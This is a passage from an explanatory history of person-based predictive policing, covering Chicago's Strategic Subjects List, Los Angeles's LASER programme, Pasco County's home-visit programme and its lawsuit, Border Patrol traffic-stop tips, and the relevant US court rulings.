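- the recent trend in the person's criminal activity

The model did not use race or sex. It gave one score for the risk of being involved in a shooting as either victim or offender, so an officer could not tell from the score which was more likely.

The department kept the formula secret. *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (The New York Times, 2017) used the released records to estimate how much each attribute counted. Age at last arrest mattered most. If two people had otherwise identical records, the one who was ten years older at their last arrest would score about 40 points lower. Having been shot or assaulted counted for more than arrests for drugs or weapons, and gang affiliation barely counted. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) estimated that age alone explained about 89% of the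 variation in scores.

The formula may have used more than the eight attributes. The View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* describes a young man from North Lawndale who had never been arrested for violence or gun possession but was one of 153 people with a score of 500. It cites South Side Weekly's reporting that a second, unpublished step adjusted scores based on a person's associates.

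Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for speeding. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) counted 399,412 people with scores in July 2018. Somebody who had been shot but never arrested could not receive a score, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they arrested. The programme therefore missed some of the people most in need of a warning, although having been shot was one of its strongest signs of risk.

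Chicago magazine calculated in 2017 that 56% of the city's Black men in their twenties had a score. That figure is better read as a measure of how many of these men police had recently arrested. The magazine took it to mean that police considered them at risk of violence, but a score could be close to zero. Any racial bias in the arrests would have affected who was on the list, even though the formula ignored race.

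A police spokesman said people came to the department's attention only if they scored 250 or above. Posadas found that 287,404 people, or 72% of those in the data, were above 250. That is about 24 for each of the department's 12,000 officers, far too many for the cut-off to help set priorities.

The very highest scores were more informative. According to The New York Times, over a third of people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. This partly reflects hindsight, because the scores included events up to July of that year, and being shot in April could add about 20 points. The 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20% of the gun violence in 2016, although the police chief had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the city's violence.

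### From offers of help to arrest reports

Wernick told Chicago magazine that the original interest was in social services, and that police should never use such a score to arrest, harass or punish anyone. The programme closest to this aim was Custom Notifications, in which police officers and community members visited people to warn them of their risk and offer help. In 2016 they attempted 1,024 visits and completed 558. Only 26 people attended a meeting where social workers and others offered support.

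Under the department's rules, a person who had received one of these visits could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. A visit meant to offer help could therefore worsen the legal position of someone the model had identified as a likely victim.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General traced several other uses:

- District commanders could treat a score as one of ten criteria for a programme in which police and prosecutors sought to detain and convict repeat offenders.
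- The department's gang strategy included the list as one of its four "technical components".
- From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in the narrative part of arrest reports.
- From July 2015, the county sheriff's office had access to the scores under a data-sharing agreement.
- The police sometimes sent prosecutors records that included defendants' scores.

In August 2017 a police spokesman told Chicago magazine that the list "is not used for enforcement". The magazine pointed out that the department's own press releases announced how many of the people arrested in gang raids had scores, a total of 280 in four raids over six months in 2016. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone arrested in the previous four years had a score, and many targets of a gang raid would have been arrested in that time. The magazine also suggested that police had arrested more people on the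 list than they had approached with offers of help, but this does not fit its own count of 558 completed visits. The written orders on repeat offenders and gangs are much better evidence that the spokesman was wrong.

### The pilot of 426 people

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot of version 1 for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). Each of Chicago's 22 police districts was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest-scoring people, plus anyone else with the model's maximum score. A central unit reviewed the names and changed some of them. On 26 March 2013 the department issued a list of 426 people and left district commanders to decide what to do about them.

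Most commanders told their officers to make contact. In seven districts, officers looked for people on the list at home or elsewhere. In ten, officers approached people on the list if they happened to see them, and the other five districts combined the two approaches. In only one district did the commander or a deputy visit people with a representative of a non-profit organisation that coordinated services. The researchers also observed 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, about two-thirds of which did not mention the list. The advice that senior officers did give included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, although the model had selected them as possible murder victims.

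The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so the researchers needed another way to estimate what would have happened to them without it. They drew on 17,754 other people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. Some had scores as high as those on the list, partly because the central unit had left names out and partly because high-risk people were unevenly spread across districts. From each person's age, arrests, police contacts, links and score, the researchers estimated *p*, the probability that someone with that history would be on the list. They then gave each person in the comparison group a weight:

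*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Someone with a 50% chance of being on the list counted as one person, and someone with a 1% chance counted as about a hundredth of a person. This weighting made the groups much more alike, raising the comparison group's average number of earlier arrests from 11.3 to 18.1, close to the average of 18.9 for people on the list. The scores remained further apart, at 269 and 209, and the researchers adjusted for that difference separately. They could not adjust for anything missing from the records. For example, if the central unit put a man on the list because it knew he was in a feud, he would have been more dangerous or in more danger than his match.

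Being on the list made no statistically significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or murdered. Three of the 426 people on the list were among the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year. The estimated chance of being shot was 20% lower for people on the list, but the standard error is so large that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 63% to a rise of about 75%. The result does not support the claim that the list protected people, but the study was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm.

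Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the decline had begun before the list existed. When the researchers repeated the calculation with false starting dates, they found similar or larger falls for every month from October 2012 to March 2013.

Being on the list seemed to make arrest for a shooting more likely. Police arrested nine people on the list for shootings in the following year, compared with five in the matched group. After statistical adjustments, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 6.7, because there were so few arrests. This was the only statistically significant result among the five outcomes the researchers tested.

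People on the list were also about 50% more likely to have had a street encounter that an officer recorded on a contact card, but these encounters did not explain the extra arrests. The police attributed the arrests to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this might have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. That is possible, but the study counted arrests, not convictions, and officers who check a list first will tend to arrest more people on it, even if others are committing just as many shootings. The researchers found no sign that the extra police attention had provoked violence, though for four of the nine arrests the records did not show when the shooting had happened.

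The pilot provides little evidence about whether a good forecast combined with real help could prevent shootings. The forecast was crude, most people on the list received no organised help, and the researchers questioned whether what the police did counted as a prevention strategy.

### Old scores and wrong assumptions in Chicago

The Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed the last two versions and found that the scores had not changed between August 2016 and 9 January 2019, when the department launched version 6. Posadas had reported in June 2017 that the department recalculated them every day.

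The failure to update scores left some people with scores they should have lost and others with no score. A man whose last arrest was in September 2012 should have dropped out of the model in September 2016, after four years without another arrest, but he kept his score for more than two years longer. A man first arrested in September 2016 had no score during that period, no matter how many times he was shot or arrested. Scores also did not fall as people grew older, because the model used age at the latest arrest rather than current age.

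The records also contained obvious errors. Some people had committed crimes after their recorded date of death, and others were listed with more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. The inspector general thought such errors affected only a small share of people, but age counted so much that a missing age could have made a person's score badly wrong.

The scores depended on arrests, and an arrest counted the same whether it led to a conviction, an acquittal or a dropped case. The inspector general took no position on whether arrests alone can predict involvement in a shooting, and they may well do so. A forecast can use information that would be an unfair reason to punish someone. But the department attached possible penalties to the visits that the scores helped to trigger, so people could face harsher treatment partly because of offences that no court had found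 they committed.

All sworn officers could look up the scores, even if their work had nothing to do with the list, and nobody monitored how they used them. Outside agencies also had access, although senior staff assured the inspector general that they did not. Staff at those agencies said they had received no guidance on what the scores meant.

Officers were also confused about who had scores. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or their associates, and a district intelligence officer said all of them were members. In the department's data, 64,947 of 398,684 people, or 16.3%, were confirmed members. Associates are a looser category, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, for the commander's estimate to be right, about 314,000 people whom the police had not confirmed as members would need to have gang ties.

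If an officer who shares the commander's belief stops a driver and finds that he has a risk score, the officer will probably assume the driver is a gang member and may be quicker to search the car or draw a weapon. The department's records would not support that assumption for five out of six people with a score.

Training did not correct this. The only training material for commanders covered version 3 of the model and described a factor that version 5 no longer used. Two commanders told the inspector general that they knew of no formal training.

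Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. By the time RAND published its study of version 1, the police said they were already using version 5, so they could dismiss the study as out of date even though they had no test of the current model. The later versions may have been better. Saunders and colleagues cite the developers' figure that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would make the forecast far more accurate than the pilot's, but it would not show whether police visits reduced the violence.

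### Points and bulletins in Los Angeles

Police in Los Angeles began Operation LASER in the Newton area in September 2011, using federal money and working with a research company, Justice & Security Strategies. By the time the city's inspector general reviewed it, 16 of the department's 21 areas had adopted it. LASER stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, and its designers compared removing violent offenders from a neighbourhood to laser surgery on a tumour. The programme sent extra patrols to "LASER zones" where gun crime was concentrated, and ranked people through its Chronic Offender Program.

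Analysts read arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, looking for anyone connected with violence or guns. They then checked that person's history in Palantir's data platform and added up points. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the rules and the changes that the department made in 2017:

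| Reason for points | Original rule | Rule from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the past two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent crime arrest in the past two years |
| "Quality police contacts" | 1 for each in the past two years | 1 for each in the past two years |

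Under the original rule, a gang member on probation with 12 such contacts and no violent crimes would have had 22 points. A man with a violent crime and a handgun arrest on his record, but no gang membership, supervision or recent contacts, would have had 10.

No document defined a quality contact. Staff told the inspector general it meant a field interview involving a gun, and some people in the database had between 20 and 45 such contacts. Counting contacts could create a feedback loop around a single person. Officers who knew a man was on the list had a reason to seek him out, and any further qualifying card they filled in raised his total.

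The 12 people with the most points in each area became its Chronic Offenders. Analysts produced a bulletin on each one, with a photograph, address, vehicles, arrests and gang affiliation, for officers to see at roll call and on their car computers. The city attorney had approved a warning for the bulletins stating that the person "is not wanted at this time" and that the bulletin alone could not justify a stop or an arrest.

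Other instructions weakened this warning. The programme's guidance told officers who saw a Chronic Offender that they "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go", and added that stops should be legal "in many situations". Bulletins in one area told officers to stop the person. Later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", which meant deciding to stop someone before finding a reason.

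### What the Los Angeles inspector general could and could not establish

The inspector general's staff visited eight areas that had used LASER for more than two years and found that each ran it differently. Five picked some people through informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points system. Three included people whose only arrests were for property crime. Two areas did not follow up with the people they chose, while patrol officers in another had orders to try to contact them every day.

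The database listed 637 people and marked 234 of them as active. It did not record when people became active or inactive, so nobody could tell how long a person had been under special attention. There were 112 people with no points, and the records contained a detailed breakdown for only 255 people. Of those 255, 44% had no more than one arrest for violence under the scoring rules, and about half had no gun-related arrest.

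The database did not include race, so the inspector general's staff looked it up for the people in active cases. About 53% were Latino, 31% Black and 15% white, compared with 49%, 34% and 12% of people arrested for serious violent crimes between 2012 and 2018. This suggests that analysts did not add much racial disparity when they chose from people arrested for violence. It does not show that the arrests were fair, and many people on the list had little history of violence.

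For most people, the recorded effects were slight. Nearly 30% had no entries about police activity after officers added them to the database. When officers attempted probation checks or other contact, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. The inspector general could connect only one complaint and one use of force to the programme. However, four of the eight areas never wrote to people to tell them they were on the list, and people who did not know about the list could not complain about it. About a third of all entries described arrests, and in most cases the records did not show whether LASER had led to them.

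The evidence that the programme reduced crime was also weak. Justice & Security Strategies, which had helped to design the programme, credited it with a fall in homicides in Newton from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The inspector general knew of no later study of its effect in Newton or elsewhere. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the LASER zones and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than the rest of their area in seven of the 13 areas compared and the same or worse in the other six, which is roughly what chance would produce.

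Even the patrol hours were unreliable. Three zones included a police building, so the system counted cars parked there as patrols. These parked cars may have accounted for up to a third of the recorded time.

PredPol's records had the same defect. The two boxes with the most visits in January 2019 both contained police facilities, and one of these boxes had 458 visits. The department also measured PredPol patrols in two ways that produced very different totals. For 2018, Palantir's system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area, while PredPol's recorded 901. In the Harbor area, the figures were 9 and 373. Palantir's figures depended on officers entering a code when they arrived and left, while PredPol's came from trackers in the cars. The earlier randomised trial in Los Angeles had also relied on officers to log their time. Eight years after it began using PredPol, the department could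 not tell from such records whether the software worked.

### How the programmes ended

The Los Angeles police stopped using the Chronic Offender lists and database in August 2018, shortly after civil liberties groups criticised them at a public meeting. The public did not learn of this until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). In April 2019 the department ended the rest of LASER, and its spokesman said the data "was inconsistent." The chief, Michel Moore, had argued at a meeting that week that data-driven programmes had led to the lowest crime rates in years, but the inspector general's figures cannot support that claim.

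The department kept PredPol for another year. Government Technology reported that it promised a manual, regular public statistics and a unit to oversee its data programmes. In April 2020 Moore cancelled the software, citing the pandemic budget crisis. BuzzFeed News quoted Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, who credited community organising instead. It is unclear whether cancelling the software saved money, because the company had been supplying it free of charge in 2019. The department may have expected to have to pay, since Moore's memo referred to a freeze on new contracts.

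The department replaced it with an approach that the guide *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021) describes as focused on places, victims and public trust. Commanders are supposed to answer for public sentiment as much as for crime figures. Police employees wrote the guide about their own department's intentions, so it is not evidence of what officers do.

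The federal grant for Chicago's programme ran out in September 2019, and the police department shut down the model on 1 November. As late as January, the department had no plan to pay for the model with its own money, and by August it still had not obtained a copy of the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology. Custom Notifications continued without the scores, and people who received a visit could still face harsher charges.

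### Controls for a list of people

Both inspectors general recommended controls for any future programme. Neither department later ran a list with those controls, so the argument for them is based on the failures they address, not on a successful test.

A list needs a fixed purpose, because the purpose determines who should see it. Chicago's inspector general wanted a written policy on permitted uses and a statement of whether a score marked someone as a likely victim, a likely offender or both. If the aim is to help people at risk of being shot, patrol officers need not receive the names. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) describe a later Chicago model that identified men for referral to READI Chicago, an experimental social service programme. Under a policy that limits a list to offering help, a visit for that purpose should not expose anyone to heavier charges.

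Restricting access means giving scores only to staff who need them and tracking which outside agencies receive them, including through arrest reports. A log of searches would also help. In Chicago, it could have shown whether detectives looked up people on the list after shootings, which RAND could not establish.

People also need a way to correct their records, and each record needs an expiry date. The Los Angeles inspector general recommended telling people that they had been selected, letting them appeal, and setting rules for removing them. The department had begun planning disclosure and appeals before it ended the programme. Chicago's inspector general accepted that the police could not wait for a verdict before counting an arrest, but wanted the model to treat arrests that led to convictions differently from those that did not. The model could count a new arrest provisionally and remove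 it if the case fails. Scores should also be deleted automatically if nobody updates them, because Chicago's four-year limit stopped working when the recalculations stopped. Deleting a score from the database still does not remove it from an old arrest report.

A department has to update its training whenever the model changes, and it should check that the training worked. If the department had asked commanders what a score meant, as the inspector general's staff did, it would have discovered the confusion about gangs years earlier.

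A department needs to evaluate each new version before using it to replace the last one. It can test accuracy fairly quickly by running the new version on old records. Finding out whether visits or services prevent shootings takes longer and requires a comparison group. Chicago would not assign people at random, but a department with more people on its list than it can help could choose whom to help by lottery. This would be fair, and it would avoid most of the guesswork in RAND's matching.

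The Los Angeles inspector general also proposed dropping the minimum number of names, because a rule that every area must list 12 people will produce 12 names even where few residents are violent. A second proposal was to cap how often officers may contact someone, which would have ruled out the daily attempts in one area. Such a cap would also matter in Florida, where a sheriff's office made home visits the centre of its programme.

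## Pasco County and the US Border Patrol: home visits and traffic stops that follow a prediction

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it expected to commit crimes, as Chicago's police had, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. Chris Nocco, who became sheriff in 2011, said his office would use data to predict where crimes were likely and who would commit them, and that deputies would then "take them out". *Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws on the office's manuals, dispatch logs and body-camera footage, and on interviews with families and former deputies.

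### How the sheriff's office chose people

Every three months a computer scored people on their criminal records. They got points for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. According to the manual, a score would be "enhanced" by an unspecified amount if the person had missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in at least five police reports, even as a victim or witness.

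Analysts then reviewed the results by hand and chose 100 "prolific offenders". They and senior commanders also named "Top 5" offenders, people they thought were important in criminal networks, but the manual gave no criteria for choosing them. The office said its programme reduced bias by using objective data, which is hard to accept when analysts made the final choice by unwritten rules.

It also said it had designed the scoring "in concert with the recommendations" of Jerry Ratcliffe, the criminologist who led the Philadelphia experiment. Ratcliffe told the Tampa Bay Times that his involvement was a two- or three-day training course in 2013.

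The office gave the reporters a list of 946 people it had targeted since 2015. At least 95 of them, or one in ten, were under 18 when the office chose them. The true number is probably higher, because the office would not say when it had added each person and the reporters left out doubtful cases. Minors made up about 7.5% of people arrested in the county. The reporters found no sign that the programme disproportionately targeted people by race in Pasco, which is overwhelmingly white.

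The office had a separate programme for schoolchildren it considered at risk of offending. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*, a pupil could fall into this category after getting a single D in a semester, being absent three or four times in a quarter, or being the victim of a personal crime. Another article in the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* series quotes the office's manual, according to which most police departments cannot know whether children have "low intelligence" or come from "broken homes". Pasco's deputies could know this because they had access to school data and records of childhood trauma.

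Such records may well help predict which children will get into trouble. A school or social worker would use the same records to decide which children need help, and a child who has been a victim of crime has done nothing to justify police attention.

### What deputies did on their visits

Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people on the offender list in five years, or about seven a day. Between September 2019 and January 2020, they went to the home of Rio Wojtecki, who was 15, at least 21 times. They also looked for him at his mother's workplace and his gym. He had been arrested once, for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend, and already had a juvenile probation officer. The office said he was a Top 5 offender because of his associates. It also said he belonged to a gang, which he and his mother denied.

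Many visits were polite, but the purpose was to apply pressure. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said his captain had told him to make the visits aggressive enough that people would want to move away. If a family refused to answer questions, his team looked for violations of local property rules, sometimes measuring the grass with a tape measure. Rodgers was suing the sheriff's office when he said this, but video supports part of his account. It shows a deputy threatening Rio's 19-year-old sister with a citation for missing house numbers unless she let deputies search the home for her brother. Deputies fined another teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens.

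Nothing in the reporting suggests that good behaviour reliably got a person off the list. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest when deputies told a family friend they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years".

Of the 21 families who described their experiences to the reporters, two were grateful for the deputies' help with their teenagers, and one father was not bothered by the visits. The others called them unhelpful or unbearable. People with a complaint may have been more willing to talk, so these interviews cannot show how most families felt.

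The office defended the programme by pointing to a fall in burglary, theft and car theft since 2011. The reporters found a similar fall in property crime in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. The programme may not have caused that rise, but because property crime fell similarly nearby, the office's main evidence does not show that the programme worked.

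### The lawsuit and what the sheriff admitted

Taylor and three other residents, Robert Jones, Tammy Heilman and Darlene Deegan, sued in federal court in March 2021. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that deputies looking for Deegan's son came to her house day after day, and that she received $3,000 in fines for minor property violations. In FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, Jones said that deputies had visited his home hundreds of times in a year and had arrested him six times and his son 16 times.

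The sheriff's office denied that this was predictive policing. It said the programme was based on criminal history or a pupil's at-risk status, and did not focus on crimes that someone might commit in future (Insurance Journal, 2021). But the manual described prolific offenders as "not likely to reform", which is a prediction, and deputies visited people because of it.

In August 2021, a judge refused to dismiss the case. The residents' lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, obtained internal records. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the firm's announcement of the settlement, quotes an email in which a deputy said the aim was to get listed people "to move away or go to prison". In a performance review, a second deputy said his most significant achievement was helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses.

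The case settled in December 2024, just before trial. The sheriff admitted that the programme had violated the residents' constitutional rights in three ways:

- *The Fourth Amendment* lets a police officer without a warrant walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor may, but the deputies' checks went beyond this.
- *The First Amendment* protects close relationships, including those within a family. The checks interfered with these relationships "directly and substantially".
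- *The Fourteenth Amendment* forbids a state to deprive people of liberty without due process. The checks interfered with the residents' liberty although no court had authorised it.

The four residents received $105,000 in total. A risk fund of the Florida sheriffs' association would pay it, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. The office promised never to resume the programme, and the federal court can enforce that promise.

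This is the clearest official admission of harm from any person-based programme so far in this history, but it is narrower than a ruling that predictive policing is unconstitutional. A settlement does not bind other sheriffs, and all three admissions concern the visits, so they do not settle whether a police force may score people at all or use school records to do it. The US Justice Department later reached an agreement with the Pasco school district over discrimination against pupils with disabilities, including in referrals to police. That agreement did not directly address the sheriff's programme, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

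### Traffic stops that begin with a Border Patrol tip

Deputies in Pasco usually told families why they were at the door, but drivers whom the US Border Patrol picks out for a stop may never learn the reason. In the Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) describe how the agency collects number plate scans from roadside cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels. An algorithm looks for unusual journeys based on a car's origin, destination and route. An agent reviews the result and may pass it to local police, who find a traffic offence and pull the driver over. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because they hide the real reason for pulling the driver over.

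In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, about 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight and drove back. Sheriff's deputies stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his vehicle and found nothing. In February 2025 a local officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, again after a Border Patrol request. Gutierrez Lugo was carrying packages and thousands of dollars in cash for a small delivery company whose customers often paid in cash. The officer found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors brought no charges, and his employer estimated that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000.

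*A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, identified two of the units behind such tips, the Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas. In May 2026 the Spokane team sent the Montana Highway Patrol a tip about Kyle Olson, who was driving from California to Wisconsin. A sergeant stopped him, told him that his number plate was partly obstructed, and added, "that's our reason for stopping you". The sergeant's written report, quoted in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, says a Border Patrol analyst had told him of possible drug trafficking. The analyst's document refers to "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The analyst had also looked at Olson's arrest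 history, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*.

Olson did have cannabis products in the car, which he said came from the licensed farm where he worked. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute. One successful tip is weak evidence of the programme's accuracy, and the other evidence is contradictory. A former agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of his stops found contraband once he had learned the patterns, but a former official in another region knew of no seizures based on travel patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's vehicle said afterwards that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

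A low success rate would not be surprising, because smugglers are rare among drivers. Suppose that 100,000 people make a quick trip to the border and 100 of them carry drugs. A rule that flags 90% of the smugglers and 1% of everyone else would flag 90 smugglers and 999 innocent people, so about 92% of the stops would be mistakes.

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution govern its use of plate readers. It told 404 Media that its analysis helps identify threats and follows the law, privacy protections and oversight requirements. It declined to discuss its methods or data sources, citing security. Smugglers could indeed use a list of suspicious routes to avoid detection, but that does not explain why the agency cannot publish how many tips it sends and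 what share lead to a seizure.

### What an officer needs before stopping someone

Under American law, the legality of a police encounter depends on what the officer knew at each stage. The Supreme Court held in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that to briefly stop someone on suspicion of crime, an officer needs more than a hunch and must be able to point to specific facts that make it reasonable to suspect that person. A risk score or an odd journey is more than a hunch, but it reflects what people with similar records tend to do and may include no fact about a crime in progress.

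In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a man in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing ran when he saw police. The Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area does not by itself justify a stop, but that the area and his unprovoked flight together justified this one. The court did not define a high-crime area, so it left open whether a prediction box could count as one.

Facts that are innocent on their own can together justify a stop. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a Border Patrol stop in Arizona that was based partly on a minivan's use of a back road popular with smugglers, the timing of its trip and the behaviour of the people inside. Government lawyers could make a similar argument for an algorithm that combines route, timing and spending, but they would have to show a judge what the algorithm had found. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer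 may act on another agency's bulletin only if that agency itself had grounds for suspicion.

A traffic offence lets the police avoid this test. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes officers in Washington, DC, suspected drug dealing and stopped a car for traffic violations. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the stop was lawful because the officers had probable cause to believe the driver had broken traffic law. Their real motive did not matter under the Fourth Amendment. Almost any driver commits some violation eventually. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

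*Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) forbids officers to prolong a traffic stop for a dog sniff without reasonable suspicion of another crime. To search the car for evidence, they need probable cause or the driver's consent. The ACLU of Maine argues that intimidated drivers often consent and that officers use unreliable dog alerts to create probable cause. Schott's lawyers allege in the Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search* that he committed no traffic offence and that the dog's alert was bogus. His lawsuit was still pending in November 2025.

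### What judges said in *United States v. Curry*

Judges argued about predictive policing in *United States v. Curry* (2020), although the outcome did not depend on a software forecast. Officers in Richmond, Virginia, were patrolling near a public housing complex after several recent shootings when they heard gunfire. They went towards the sound, found several men walking away and told them to lift their shirts to show whether they had guns. Billy Curry did not fully comply, and after a struggle the officers found a revolver.

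The government argued that the emergency justified the stop even without suspicion of Curry in particular. The federal appeals court for the region disagreed by nine votes to six, because the officers had no description of a suspect and did not know exactly where the shots had come from. The prosecution therefore could not use the gun as evidence.

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, called the decision a "gut-punch to predictive policing". He thought it would discourage police from sending officers to dangerous neighbourhoods and would most hurt poor residents, who cannot pay for private security. Judge Stephanie Thacker answered that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that predictive policing had doubtful benefits and a serious risk of racial bias. Chief Judge Roger Gregory objected to the idea that people in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods should have to accept weaker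 rights in return for safety.

Wilkinson's concern about victims is serious, but the ruling did not stop the police from patrolling hot spots. Officers could still go to the complex, be seen there and respond to gunfire, as long as they did not treat everyone nearby as a suspect. The opinions also give little guidance on a case like Olson's, where the police have both a prediction about one person and a traffic offence.

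### The privacy harm of combined records

Federal agents knew that Schott had travelled to Carrizo Springs, which town he had slept in, that he had met a female colleague at the hotel in the morning, and that they had driven together to a business meeting. A driver who saw his number plate, or a clerk at the hotel where he stayed, would have learned much less. Someone who combined a few more weeks of such records with his bank statements could make a good guess at his religion, his health and the state of his marriage.

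This is hard to address under the law because courts have usually judged each record separately. They have generally allowed police to photograph plates on public roads. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they have given to a bank. Two years later, Congress restored some protection with a law that generally requires federal agencies to use a formal process, such as a subpoena, to get bank records. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* reports that Customs and Border Protection has refused to say how it obtained the financial data, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether it followed that law.

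The Supreme Court moved towards judging records by what they reveal together in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though the phone company already has them, because the records reveal so much about the person's life. The court called its decision narrow and did not decide whether the same reasoning covers a large network of plate readers. The comparison is reasonable because the network is so large. The Border Patrol for a time had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through one company alone, Flock Safety, which said in 2025 that it had paused its pilot programme with the agency.

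Combining records also changes their purpose. A Pasco teacher recorded a D to show that a pupil was struggling, and the sheriff's office used it as a sign of future crime. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson told the Tampa Bay Times that sensitive information about children should stay with "people who can offer help". Tax law already limits such reuse. In 2026 a federal appeals court found that the US tax authority had broken the law by sharing taxpayers' information with the Department of Homeland Security. However, no public evidence connects those records to the Border Patrol's targeting teams.

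The combination can be misleading as well as intrusive. In Gutierrez Lugo's case, cash, a trailer and a road towards Mexico looked like money laundering. His employer could explain all three, but the explanation was not in any database.

### Why a hidden prediction is hard to challenge

A driver who gets a warning about an air freshener and drives away has no reason to suspect that an algorithm was involved. Olson found out because prosecutors charged him and had to give his lawyers documents. Schott found out by suing, and his lawyers had to recover messages that a deputy had deleted from a group chat with federal agents. People whom officers search and release without charge could best show that the predictions are often wrong, but they are the least likely to see the evidence.

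Officers can hide the tip even in a criminal case. The deputy in Schott's case testified that he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports to acknowledge a tip without revealing much about it. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid disclosing details of its hidden cameras. Lawyers call it parallel construction when investigators build a second, ordinary-looking trail of evidence to conceal the first. A judge who sees only the second trail cannot ask whether the prediction was accurate or whether the agency obtained the data lawfully.

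Disclosure alone would not be enough, because under *Whren* a driver who proves that a prediction prompted the stop still loses on that point if the traffic offence was real. He can argue that officers kept him too long or searched without good grounds. He can also claim that police selected him because of his race, which would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. To prove that, he would probably need to know whom else the system had flagged, and only the agency has that information.

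The Pasco residents had an easier task because deputies had recorded themselves explaining the programme. But the manual gave people no way to check whether they were on the list or to appeal. In a case led by Southern Legal Counsel, a state appeals court ruled that the sheriff's office broke Florida's public records law by refusing to release documents about the programme.

Members of Congress from both parties have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate warrantless surveillance of bank records. *Wyden, Davidson, Jayapal and Biggs Call for GAO Investigation*, from Representative Jayapal's office, points to gaps in court oversight and in notice to the people affected. To review traffic stops, an auditor would need a record of every tip, the data behind it, the offence the officer cited, the length of the stop and what, if anything, the search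 found.

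## Pittsburgh: a forecasting programme designed with safeguards

From 2017 to 2019, police in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on a place-based programme that avoided several faults of programmes in other cities. It made no predictions about named people, and its designers wanted to prevent violence without increasing arrests. The results were good, but the city told residents almost nothing about the programme, which was a serious failing.

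### What went into the forecasts

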